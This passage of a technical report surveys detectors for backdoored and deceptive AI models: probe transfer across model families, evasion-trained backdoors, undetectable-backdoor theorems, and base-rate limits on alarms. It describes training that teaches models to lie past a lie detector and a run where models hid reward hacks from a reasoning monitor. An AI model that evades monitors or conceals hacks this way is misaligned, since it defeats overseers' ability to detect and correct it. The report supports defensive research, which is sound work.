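The two-number layer from the section on probes shows what goes wrong. There the probe's direction was (3, 1), the average dangerous example was at (5, 2) and the average safe example at (2, 1), so they scored 17 and 7. Suppose a second model holds exactly the same information but with its coordinates given a quarter turn, so that (*p*, *q*) in the first model becomes (−*q*, *p*) in the second. The dangerous average is now at (−2, 5) and the safe average at (−1, 2). The old probe gives

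3 × (−2) + 5 = −1 and 3 × (−1) + 2 = −1,

so it can't tell them apart. The direction (−1, 3) would give 17 and 7 again.

A developer with dangerous examples could simply train a new probe. A developer without them can try to learn how the two sets of coordinates correspond. *PRISM* (2026) describes one way of doing this, for a smaller model *S* and a larger model *R* from the same family:

1. Give both models the same harmless inputs *x*, and record their activations *A*ₛ(*x*) and *A*ᵣ(*x*) at a chosen layer of each.
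2. Subtract each model's average, and keep only the directions along which its activations vary most.
3. Fit a linear map from one model to the other, so that *A*ᵣ(*x*) ≈ *WA*ₛ(*x*) + *b*.
4. Use *W* to carry the old direction into the new model's coordinates.

The fitting method is ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖*A*ᵣ(*x*) − *WA*ₛ(*x*) − *b*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖².

The sum measures how badly the map predicts the second model's activations. The last term keeps the entries of *W* small, so that the map does not fit noise.

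In the example, two shared inputs are enough to determine *W* if *λ* is negligible and *b* is zero. One input produces (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second, and the other produces (0, 1) in the first and (−1, 0) in the second. The matrix *W* therefore has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and multiplying it by (3, 1) gives (−1, 3), the direction that works in the second model.

A developer can also translate the activations instead of the probe. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) converts one model's activations into the other's coordinates and applies the existing probe there.

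Either way, the shared inputs limit how good the map can be. If every input in the example had left the first model's second number at zero, there would be no data on how to map that number, and ridge regression would set the corresponding column of *W* to zero. The map would then lose any mechanism that appeared only in the second number. Dropping the directions with little variation, as in step 2, carries the same risk. The risk is a particular concern for backdoors because a mechanism that stays inactive on harmless inputs may add very little to the variation used to fit the map.

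### How well translated directions work

Translation should be easiest between models of the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tests probes moved from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. It also takes directions that change the language of Gemma 2 2B's answers and moves them to Gemma 2 9B. Both tests involve harmless properties and closely related models, so success in them is weak evidence that the method would work for deception in an unrelated model.

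*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) tested whether a detector built for one model family works on another. Syed fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code, which made them put code into answers to unrelated questions. In each family, the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' average activations gave a direction that distinguished the two models with 99.6 percent accuracy. Syed then used ridge regression to map each family's direction into the activation spaces of the other three.

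The translated directions varied widely in accuracy. Gemma's direction separated the fine-tuned from the original activations with 90 percent accuracy in Ministral and 87 percent in Llama, but Qwen's direction was only 23 percent accurate in Gemma. That is far below the 50 percent that guessing would give, although Syed describes all twelve translations as better than chance. Qwen's translated direction pointed roughly the wrong way, so reversing it would give 77 percent accuracy, but a developer with no labelled examples from the new model wouldn't know to do that.

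The high figures also need qualification. Syed used the same 115 prompts to find the directions, fit the maps and measure accuracy, and 115 prompts can determine a map in at most 115 of a layer's many directions. Syed also labelled activations "misaligned" if they came from the fine-tuned model, whether or not its answer was bad, so the probe may detect the fine-tuning rather than the misbehaviour. As a check, Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code, and the resulting direction had an accuracy of 50 percent and an effect size of 0.0. This suggests that the secure code hardly changed the activations. A harmless fine-tune that did change them would have been a better test.

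*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compares activations across three models without fitting a map. Each model receives the same 48 neutral prompts, and Nyoma describes any activation by its cosine similarity to each of the 48 activations those prompts produce in the same model. Every activation becomes a list of 48 numbers, whatever the size of the model's layers. A quarter turn like the one above would leave these lists unchanged, because it changes the coordinates but not the angles between activations. Stretching a model's activations in one direction does change the angles, so the method does not remove every difference between models.

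Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B about 24 facts, either directly or with an instruction to play a role in which the true answer was wrong. A probe trained on one family distinguished lies from honest answers in the others with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98, averaging 0.933. When the tested family's lies came from a bluffing game instead of role-play, the average was 0.821.

These results may partly reflect prompt length, because the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the direct questions. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer to and from Phi-3 failed or reversed. The AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe scored almost every honest answer as more deceptive than almost every lie. The padding changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly,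 so Nyoma can't say whether the original result depended on length or the padding itself caused the reversal. Reasonably controlled evidence of transfer therefore exists for only one pair of small families, Qwen and SmolLM2. The models were also told to lie every time, so these lies have the same problem as other role-play examples of deception.

A detector avoids the coordinate problem if it reads something that means the same in every model, such as the probability of a given word rather than the value of the 700th activation. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes a probe that detects attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The probe reads the model's output probabilities over a fixed piece of text added to the prompt. The researchers trained it on one model and applied it to others without retraining, using Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 109 billion parameters. Transfer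 was consistently strong between several models of the same family, and the probe kept substantial predictive power across many pairs from different families. However, such a detector can find only what shows up in the probabilities.

When a detector fails on another model family, the cause may be new examples rather than the new model. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that deception probes can fail on a new set of examples even when the model stays the same. The probes seemed to rely on surface features of their training text. Restricting a probe to a few directions, which a language model chose by reading examples of what each direction responded to, closed 78 percent of the gap to the best achievable probe on a test about insider trading, but only 25 percent on a test about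 deliberate underperformance. If a probe fails after a developer changes both the model family and the examples, the developer can't tell which change caused the failure.

Labelled examples are therefore more useful in a library than directions. A developer can use the examples to train a new probe for each model with little compute and check it on held-out cases, without translating directions between models.

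### Thresholds and finished detectors

Most of these experiments report AUROCs, which depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't measure whether a threshold chosen on one model works on another. Suppose the second model in the example also had activations twice as large. The correct direction would then give the dangerous average 34 and the safe average 14. The dangerous average would still be higher, but the old threshold of 12 would flag both.

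Nyoma handled differences of scale by standardising each model's numbers separately, which amounts to recalibrating the detector on the new model. It is unclear how this would work on real traffic. The average is a convenient threshold in an experiment with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, because it falls between the two groups, but if lies are rare it falls among the honest answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every family in the fixed-output test, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One threshold could work for every family because the final score measures how similar a model's answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1 that doesn't depend on the model's internals. The threshold didn't cause the misses, since the missed models scored close to zero. But 13 clean models is a small sample, and even if the true false positive rate were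 20 percent, a sample of that size would produce no alarms about one time in eighteen.

TrojAI's evaluators ran the most direct test of whole detectors. They took the detectors, already trained and set, that teams had submitted to three rounds on image classifiers, in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. The test was limited to image classifiers because these detectors can't run on other kinds of model, such as language models.

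Detectors from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers generalised best. The team's August detectors did well on August's models, generalised slightly to December's and did poorly on February's. Its December detectors did well on December's models, and several also did well on August's, but none did well on February's. Its February detectors did well on February's and August's models and reasonably on December's. Other teams' detectors generalised less well. The December detectors from a team that included the University of California, San Diego did poorly on both other rounds, and SRI's February detectors did well only on February's models.

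Reese and colleagues count the growing breadth of the Purdue team's detectors as a success of the programme. This success is limited, because by February the team had already worked on the earlier rounds. A developer with a library needs old detectors to work on new models, and none of these teams had good results in that direction.

Part of the weakness may come from the detectors' thresholds rather than from what they measure. The evaluators scored the detectors by cross-entropy, in which a detector that gives the true answer a probability of *p* receives a loss of −log *p*. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 per model, while giving the true answer a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. A detector that ranked the new models correctly would therefore still score badly if its threshold was misplaced and its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The published comparison doesn't separate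 threshold errors from ranking errors.

The evaluators also checked for overfitting within the February round by comparing results on the training models with results on models the teams hadn't seen. Three early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the training models but poorly on the unseen ones. The next submission did worse on the training models but better on the unseen ones, and met the round's target. The evaluators found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test models by submitting repeatedly, since results on the test models were not much better than those on a set of models held in reserve.

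### Failing to control a backdoor

Some of the evidence against transfer comes from attempts to steer models, which don't test whether a detector transfers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports an attempt to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are open models that someone has altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and whoever altered one could have added a backdoor at the same time.

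The researchers built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's work on sleeper agents and pushed the models' activations along it. This was no better at switching off the backdoor than pushing in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it.

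This result is evidence against using a generic probe direction to fix a backdoored model. The direction could still work as a detector, because detection requires only reading a score, not changing the model's behaviour. A direction can reliably accompany a backdoor without helping to cause the behaviour. Testing detection would have required comparing the direction's scores on prompts with and without the trigger.

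In Nyoma's experiments, the direction that separated lies from honest answers in Qwen did not make the model lie when added to its activations, or tell the truth when subtracted. Adding it removed the correct answer on all eight test questions, which at first looked like success, but the model was writing nonsense, such as "Snowfall" where the answer should have been Everest. When Nyoma required a plausible false answer, none of the eight responses qualified.

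A successful push may also be weak evidence about the direction. In six of the twelve pairs, Syed's translated directions reduced the number of answers containing stray code by 13 to 46 out of 115, but random directions of the same size, or directions at right angles, did about as well. In three of the four families, such controls had almost no effect when Syed matched them in size to the model's own direction. The translated directions were probably larger, and a large enough push in any direction may stop a model from writing code as it usually does.

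*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more general reason to treat the two questions separately. Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Models can thus respond to steering in complicated ways even when a simple probe can detect the same concept.

### Refitting an anomaly detector to each model

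An anomaly detector avoids most of these difficulties. Its builder runs the trusted set through the new model, computes a new average and covariance, and chooses a new threshold from the harmless scores. The builder doesn't have to transfer a direction between models or find dangerous examples first. Zhong and Raghunathan likewise derive their detector's directions and normal ranges separately from each model.

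When a detector is refitted on each new model, only the method has to transfer, but the method can still fail. EleutherAI's refitted detectors worked well on Mistral's answers about city populations. They barely beat chance on Llama's, although Llama had also learned the unusual behaviour on that task, and nobody has explained the difference.

A developer who had refitted the detector to Llama would have had no warning of this, because the trusted set can be used to measure how many harmless inputs the detector flags, but not how many dangerous ones it misses. The developer also has to choose a layer and a way of measuring distance, and the best choice for one model may be a poor one for the next. To find out, the developer needs some examples of anomalous behaviour in the new model, perhaps from a backdoor planted in a copy of it. So although an anomaly detector can be fitted without dangerous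 examples, it has to be tested on some for every new model.

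## What changes when the attacker or the model adapts

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from models that nobody had altered to evade the detector being tested. Adaptive evasion is a change in an attack or a model that lowers a detector's score while the dangerous behaviour remains. An outsider who knows how a detector works may design a backdoor that it misses. A developer may reward a model for low scores, on purpose or by mistake, and training may then lower the scores without removing the behaviour. A model may also act to avoid detection.

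Malware authors routinely evade detectors, and researchers acting as attackers have evaded detectors for AI models. Training has also produced evasion, both in experiments and in one of Google's training runs. A model might also, on its own initiative, evade detectors that read its activations, but this is still mainly a fear, and the evidence for it is indirect.

### Why a known detector is a fixed target

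An attacker who has a copy of a published signature can test a backdoored model in private and release it only once it passes. Detection rates measured on models that weren't built to evade the signature are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector will work on the models defenders meet. Microsoft, for example, tested its scanner on backdoors that weren't designed to escape it.

An anomaly detector contains no description of the danger, but its builder must choose a layer, a distance measure and a threshold. Someone who knows these choices knows which internal states will pass. If the threshold is a distance of 3 from the trusted average, every state closer than that passes, whatever it leads the model to do. The builder can keep the trusted set secret, but an attacker can often estimate the average from similar prompts. Refitting the detector to each new model changes the numbers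 but not the method.

Publishing a signature weakens it less when it detects a feature the attacker can't do without, as vulnerability signatures do. Whether backdoored models must have a recognisable feature of this kind is partly a mathematical question.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the amount requested.

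The problem is defined by three procedures. *Train* produces a classifier with no backdoor, *Backdoor* produces a backdoored classifier and a key, and *Activate* uses the key to change any input slightly so that the backdoored classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifiers that *Backdoor* produces from those that *Train* produces. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

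Goldwasser and colleagues first consider a tester who can only give the classifier inputs and read its answers. They prove that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof uses digital signatures, which are unrelated to signature detectors. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored classifier changes its answer only when an input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the key can't find an input on which it misbehaves.

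Even a tester who can read the classifier's weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail. But that tester might notice the part of the network that checks for digital signatures, because this construction doesn't hide it.

In the stronger theorems, a tester who sees the weights and the training data still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. The theorems cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose weights keep their random starting values while only the output layer learns. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. One theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other assumes that the planted clique problem, finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph, is hard.

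These backdoors have a weakness that the ones based on digital signatures lack. The same small change works on every input, so anyone who sees one altered application beside the original can reuse that change. A tester with such a pair could prove the backdoor exists by making the same change to other applications.

Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The bank adds different random noise to several copies of each application and averages the classifier's answers, which neutralises any backdoor that depends on a change much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can get around this defence too, by preparing a larger change.

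### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task for the defender, recognising a trigger when it arrives. They turn the contest that the Alignment Research Center had sketched in 2022 into a precise game:

1. The defender commits to a detection strategy, and the attacker learns what it is.
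2. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function *f*, which answers 0 or 1, from some class of functions.
3. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
4. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, and on at most a share *ε* of all inputs.
5. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

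The attacker moves second and knows the detector, which stays fixed during the game. But the attacker can't choose the trigger, or see it before choosing *f*. Suppose the class contains only functions that return 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose the *f* whose special point is the trigger, then make *f*\* by moving that point somewhere else at random. Whether the function was *f* or *f*\*, the defender would see one special point and an unrelated input, and could only guess.

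With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and *d* is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. The defender does well if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The winning strategy is a kind of anomaly detector. The defender predicts the answer on the suspect input from the function's answers on *m* − 1 random inputs, with *m* about 1/(5*ε*). There is at most a one in five chance that *f* and *f*\* differ on any of these inputs. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh random inputs, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer on the suspect input. With enough votes, the chance of error is at most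 about 3*d*/*m*. If *d* is 10 and *ε* is one in 100,000, then *m* is about 20,000 and the chance of error is at most about 0.15 percent.

That strategy takes exponential time in general, so Christiano and colleagues also study efficient defenders. An efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient strategy does noticeably better than guessing, provided that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. This kind of obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from.

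Decision trees show that reading the mechanism can be much faster than learning the function. A decision tree checks input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, one input in 2ᵏ reaches a given leaf *k* steps down. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1 percent of inputs (1,000/2²⁰) end 20 or more steps down.

Suppose the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. Every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both the original tree and the backdoored tree gets a changed answer. If both leaves were fewer than 20 steps down, there would be too many such inputs, so at least one leaf must be 20 or more steps down. That leaf is almost always the backdoored tree's, because the trigger is random and random inputs rarely end that deep in the original tree. The defender can flag any input that ends 20 or more steps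 down and be wrong only about 0.1 percent of the time. This requires no trusted examples and no more computation than evaluating the tree once.

### What the theorems leave open

All the impossibility results depend on conjectures. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, which no one has done. The hardness of the lattice and planted clique problems is also unproved, and cryptographers have built indistinguishability obfuscation only by assuming that other problems are hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of these problems would remove the impossibility result that relies on its hardness, but someone would still have to build the detector. An algorithm that was faster than today's but not polynomial-time might only force the attacker to use longer keys.

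For present models, the conjectures matter less than how the attacker plants the backdoor. Both impossibility proofs allow the attacker to construct the function directly or tamper with its random numbers, whereas most known backdoors in language models come from training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that poisoning the training data gives the attacker no cryptographic advantage. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and the attacker uses it only to label training examples. If the trained model also responds correctly to new inputs, it has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't use training examples to plant a rule that no efficient procedure can learn, even though such a rule would be safe from the defender.

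Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker tried to plant one of two secret rules. The easy rule depended on the number in one secret position, and the hard rule on a secret weighted sum of all 16. With 10,000 triggers in training, the backdoor followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's reconstruction was 85 to 93 percent accurate. On the hard rule, the attacker and defender were both about 50 percent accurate, no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

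The result also limits the scope of the proof, described in the section on probes, that no efficient detector could catch certain fanatics. Those fanatics follow a pseudorandom rule that they could not have learned from labelled examples alone.

Kaneko's defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which someone scanning a downloaded model doesn't have. Trigger inversion can sometimes supply them. For triggers made of several strings that must all appear together, it worked well enough with up to eight strings but mostly failed with ten. Reconstructing a rule is also a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who writes the weights directly. Kaneko cites work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models.

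The encouraging theorems don't carry over easily to language models either. If the VC dimension of a model with 8 billion weights were also about 8 billion, an error of 1 percent would require *m* = 2.4 trillion examples for every vote. Real attackers can also choose their triggers, which the game forbids because defence would otherwise be hopeless. The theorems rule out a detector that works against every possible attacker, but whether a particular detector works on a particular trained network is a question for experiment.

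### A test on a model trained to evade

Keenan and colleagues ran one such experiment when they evaluated functional attribution, which changes a model's weights slightly and checks which responses change together. Besides their ordinary backdoored models, they trained one with an added penalty for differences between its activations on harmless and triggered inputs. This model still behaved as intended on every test prompt.

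| Detector | AUROC on the evasive model |
|---|---|
| Functional attribution | 1.000 |
| TED | 0.910 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.660 |
| VAE | 0.365 |

The four detectors with the lower scores all read activations. The VAE detector did worse than chance, usually rating triggered inputs as more normal than harmless ones. TED remained fairly accurate, so evasion aimed at activations in general did not defeat every detector that reads them.

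Keenan and colleagues describe functional attribution as invariant to this attack because it doesn't depend on activation patterns. The perfect score shows that a backdoor hidden from one kind of detector can still be visible to another. But the evasive training didn't target functional attribution, so the score doesn't show that the method would resist an attacker who did.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the evasive training, because it included no matching model without that training. All activation-based detectors except VAE scored even lower on the contextual-trigger model, which had the same number of training examples but no training in evasion.

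### When training rewards a low score

A developer with a good lie detector may want to use it during training to teach the model to be honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether the model becomes honest or only learns to pass the detector. The study used about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

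The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a probe to recognise deceptive answers, using 5 percent of the examples.
2. Run the probe on the remaining examples. A truthful answer is worth 1, a lie that the probe misses is worth 2, and a lie that it catches is worth −1.
3. Simulate people choosing between the two answers. They choose the truthful answer, worth *R*ₜ, over the deceptive one, worth *R*_d, with probability exp(*R*ₜ)/(exp(*R*ₜ) + exp(*R*_d)).
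4. Train a language model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, on those choices.

The simulated people therefore prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73 percent of the time. They represent reviewers who like a pleasing answer and don't notice that it is false. The formula gives 12 percent for a detected lie, although the paper reports 5 percent.

A short calculation shows where the danger lies. If the probe catches a share *p* of lies, the average lie is worth

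2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*,

which is more than the truth only if *p* is below one third. The probes in the experiment caught between 35 and 99.8 percent of lies, so a model would gain nothing on average by lying at random. It would gain by finding the particular lies that the probe misses.

The results fit this calculation. GRPO, a training method in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores, gives the model many chances to find such lies. Some models trained this way gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time. GRPO produced honest models if the probe caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and so explores much less, kept deception below 25 percent at realistic detection rates, though a rate near 25 percent is still too high to call a model honest.

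Cundy and Gleave ran the probe on the original model's activations, not on those of the model in training. The evasive models therefore learned to write lies that the probe didn't detect from the original model's activations. The experiment doesn't show that they learned to disguise their own internal states, which would be more worrying for anyone who monitors a model by probing its own activations.

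In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way of earning a good grade without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

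During the run, terms related to such hacks became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so someone who counted only the open mentions would have seen a slight improvement.

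In a comparable run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, and Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run involved only text, not a detector that reads activations. A penalty on a probe's score might have a similar effect, but this case doesn't show that it would, or how quickly.

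### Models that act to avoid detection

Neither case requires any intent from the model. Training favours whatever earns a good score, so a model can learn to lie undetected without knowing that a detector exists. To evade a detector on purpose, a model would have to suspect that something is monitoring it and be able to change what the detector reads.

Some models speculate about monitoring. OpenAI describes a test about falsifying logs in which a model reasoned that the evaluation might "compute some classification (embedding) of our response" to decide whether it had revealed misconduct. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so the model came close to guessing that its testers might use a probe, though this doesn't show that it could evade one. OpenAI notes that the model mentioned both an evaluation and a training environment, which makes it hard to tell which it thought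 it was in.

The evidence that models can change what a monitor reads comes from their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reported that leading models had little control over the form of their reasoning. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control, and that better base models can do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though it calls its measures of both abilities imperfect. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist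 yet.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads an agent's actions and reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on actions and activations.

A model that can control its text may not be able to control its activations. It can replace one word with another, but its activations are the computation that chooses the words, and it normally can't see a probe's score. Deliberately evading a probe is therefore probably harder than controlling text, although this is only an argument. A model can also escape a probe without trying to, as one trained to hold hostile views sincerely did in Haralambiev's experiment.

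### Detectors kept out of training

The main defense against a model learning to evade detectors during training is to hold some detectors out. The developer may use one detector to train the model but never lets the held-out detector affect the rewards, the choice of training data or the labels. If the first detector raises fewer alarms as training continues but the held-out detector does not, the model has probably learned to evade the first.

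Researchers discovered the problem in both training cases in roughly this way. Google's penalty affected the reasoning, but its researchers also examined the solutions and found that signs of hacking had become more common. Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o judge the finished models' answers, which revealed lies that the lie detector had missed. GPT-4o's judgments matched human labels 91 percent of the time.

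A held-out detector helps only if it would fail in different cases from the detector used in training. A second probe on the same layer, trained on similar examples, may miss the same lies. In Keenan and colleagues' test, the detectors that read activations shared a weakness, and the one that worked perfectly measured something other than activations. The researchers haven't yet measured how independent the two kinds of detector are.

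Keeping a detector out of training is also harder than it sounds. Cundy and Gleave point out that merely showing an alarm to the people who label answers is equivalent to training with the detector, because the alarm changes their labels. Choosing between finished models has a similar effect. Suppose a held-out detector catches 95 percent of deceptive models, and a developer whose training always produces deceptive models starts again after every alarm. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 models passes is

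1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a developer keeps trying new models until one passes the detector, it may release a deceptive model that the detector missed, even though nobody trained against the detector. The developer can reduce this risk by finding the cause of each alarm before trying again, and by recording how many models failed before one passed.

Holding a detector out of training does not stop an outsider who already knows how it works from evading it, so a detector used against outsiders has to be secret or new. An attacker cannot change copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but defenders can keep testing those copies with methods invented later, as CloudAV did with old files. Later testing comes too late for anyone the backdoor has already harmed, and the attacker can study the new detector before releasing another model.

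## False alarms, thresholds and combined detectors

A detector can fail in practice even if nobody tries to evade it, because harmless cases usually far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a developer monitors *N* cases, and a share *b* of them, the base rate, is dangerous. A detector that catches a share *d* of the dangerous cases and flags a share *f* of the harmless ones raises *Nbd* real alarms and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false ones. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives Bayes' rule:

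P(danger | alarm) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When danger is rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so half of the alarms are real if the false positive rate *f* is about equal to *bd*, the base rate times the detection rate. If danger occurs once in 100,000 cases, a detector that catches nearly all of them needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be real.

### How often an alarm is real

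Axelsson applied this rule to an imaginary computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing nearly a third of the intrusions barely changes the share of alarms that are real, but a higher false positive rate makes almost every alarm false. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the last row means about 100 false alarms a day. A security officer might have time to check them all, but would find at most two intrusions and soon stop caring. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people have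 lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), an earlier version of the argument, Axelsson doubted that even signature detectors could catch half of the intrusions with only one false alarm in 100,000 events. By 2000 he had more test results, and the best signature detector in a US military evaluation had come close to his target, though on simulated traffic. All the anomaly detectors in his comparison had false positive rates at least ten times his target.

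Nobody knows how often deployed AI models behave dangerously, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. One episode in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99 percent of dangerous episodes and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In 10 million episodes, it catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, reviewers spend about 84 hours for each dangerous episode they find. If the detector flagged only one in 100,000 harmless episodes, it would raise about 100 false alarms, about half of all alarms would be real, and reviewers would spend about ten minutes for each dangerous episode they found.

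We learn little about the detector from the episodes where it raises no alarm. In this example 99.999 percent of episodes are harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999 percent of the time.

### What a high AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. The part of the curve with a false positive rate below one in 100,000 contributes at most 0.00001 to that area. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still be useless at the only thresholds that produce few enough false alarms for a developer to handle.

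Two detectors can have the same AUROC of 0.99 but differ in how many dangerous cases they can catch without false alarms. Detector A gives 1 percent of harmless cases a higher score than any dangerous case and the other 99 percent a lower one, so it can't catch any dangerous case without also flagging that 1 percent. Detector B ranks 98 percent of dangerous cases above every harmless case and scores the remaining 2 percent as if they were harmless, so it can catch 98 percent of dangerous cases without any false alarms.

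Precision, the share of alarms that are real, can mislead in a similar way if the test set contains a far higher proportion of dangerous cases than real traffic does. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that screens prompts before they reach a language model. The classifier flags a prompt as unfamiliar if the prompt's Mahalanobis distance from both the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt exceeds a threshold. The researchers tested it on 1,050 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and 954 prompts in ordinary language. It flagged 95.5 percent of the jailbreaks, with a precision of 96.8 percent.

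These figures imply that the detector also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5 percent. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than 3 percent of its alarms would be real. The researchers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on the training prompts, which should flag about 1 percent of similar prompts. The rate on new prompts was more than three times as high, so a developer should measure false alarms on data not used to build the detector.

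### Why both approaches produce false alarms

A library of signatures accumulates false alarms as it grows. If 200 signatures each flag 0.1 percent of harmless cases, and their errors are independent, the share of harmless cases that raise at least one alarm is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

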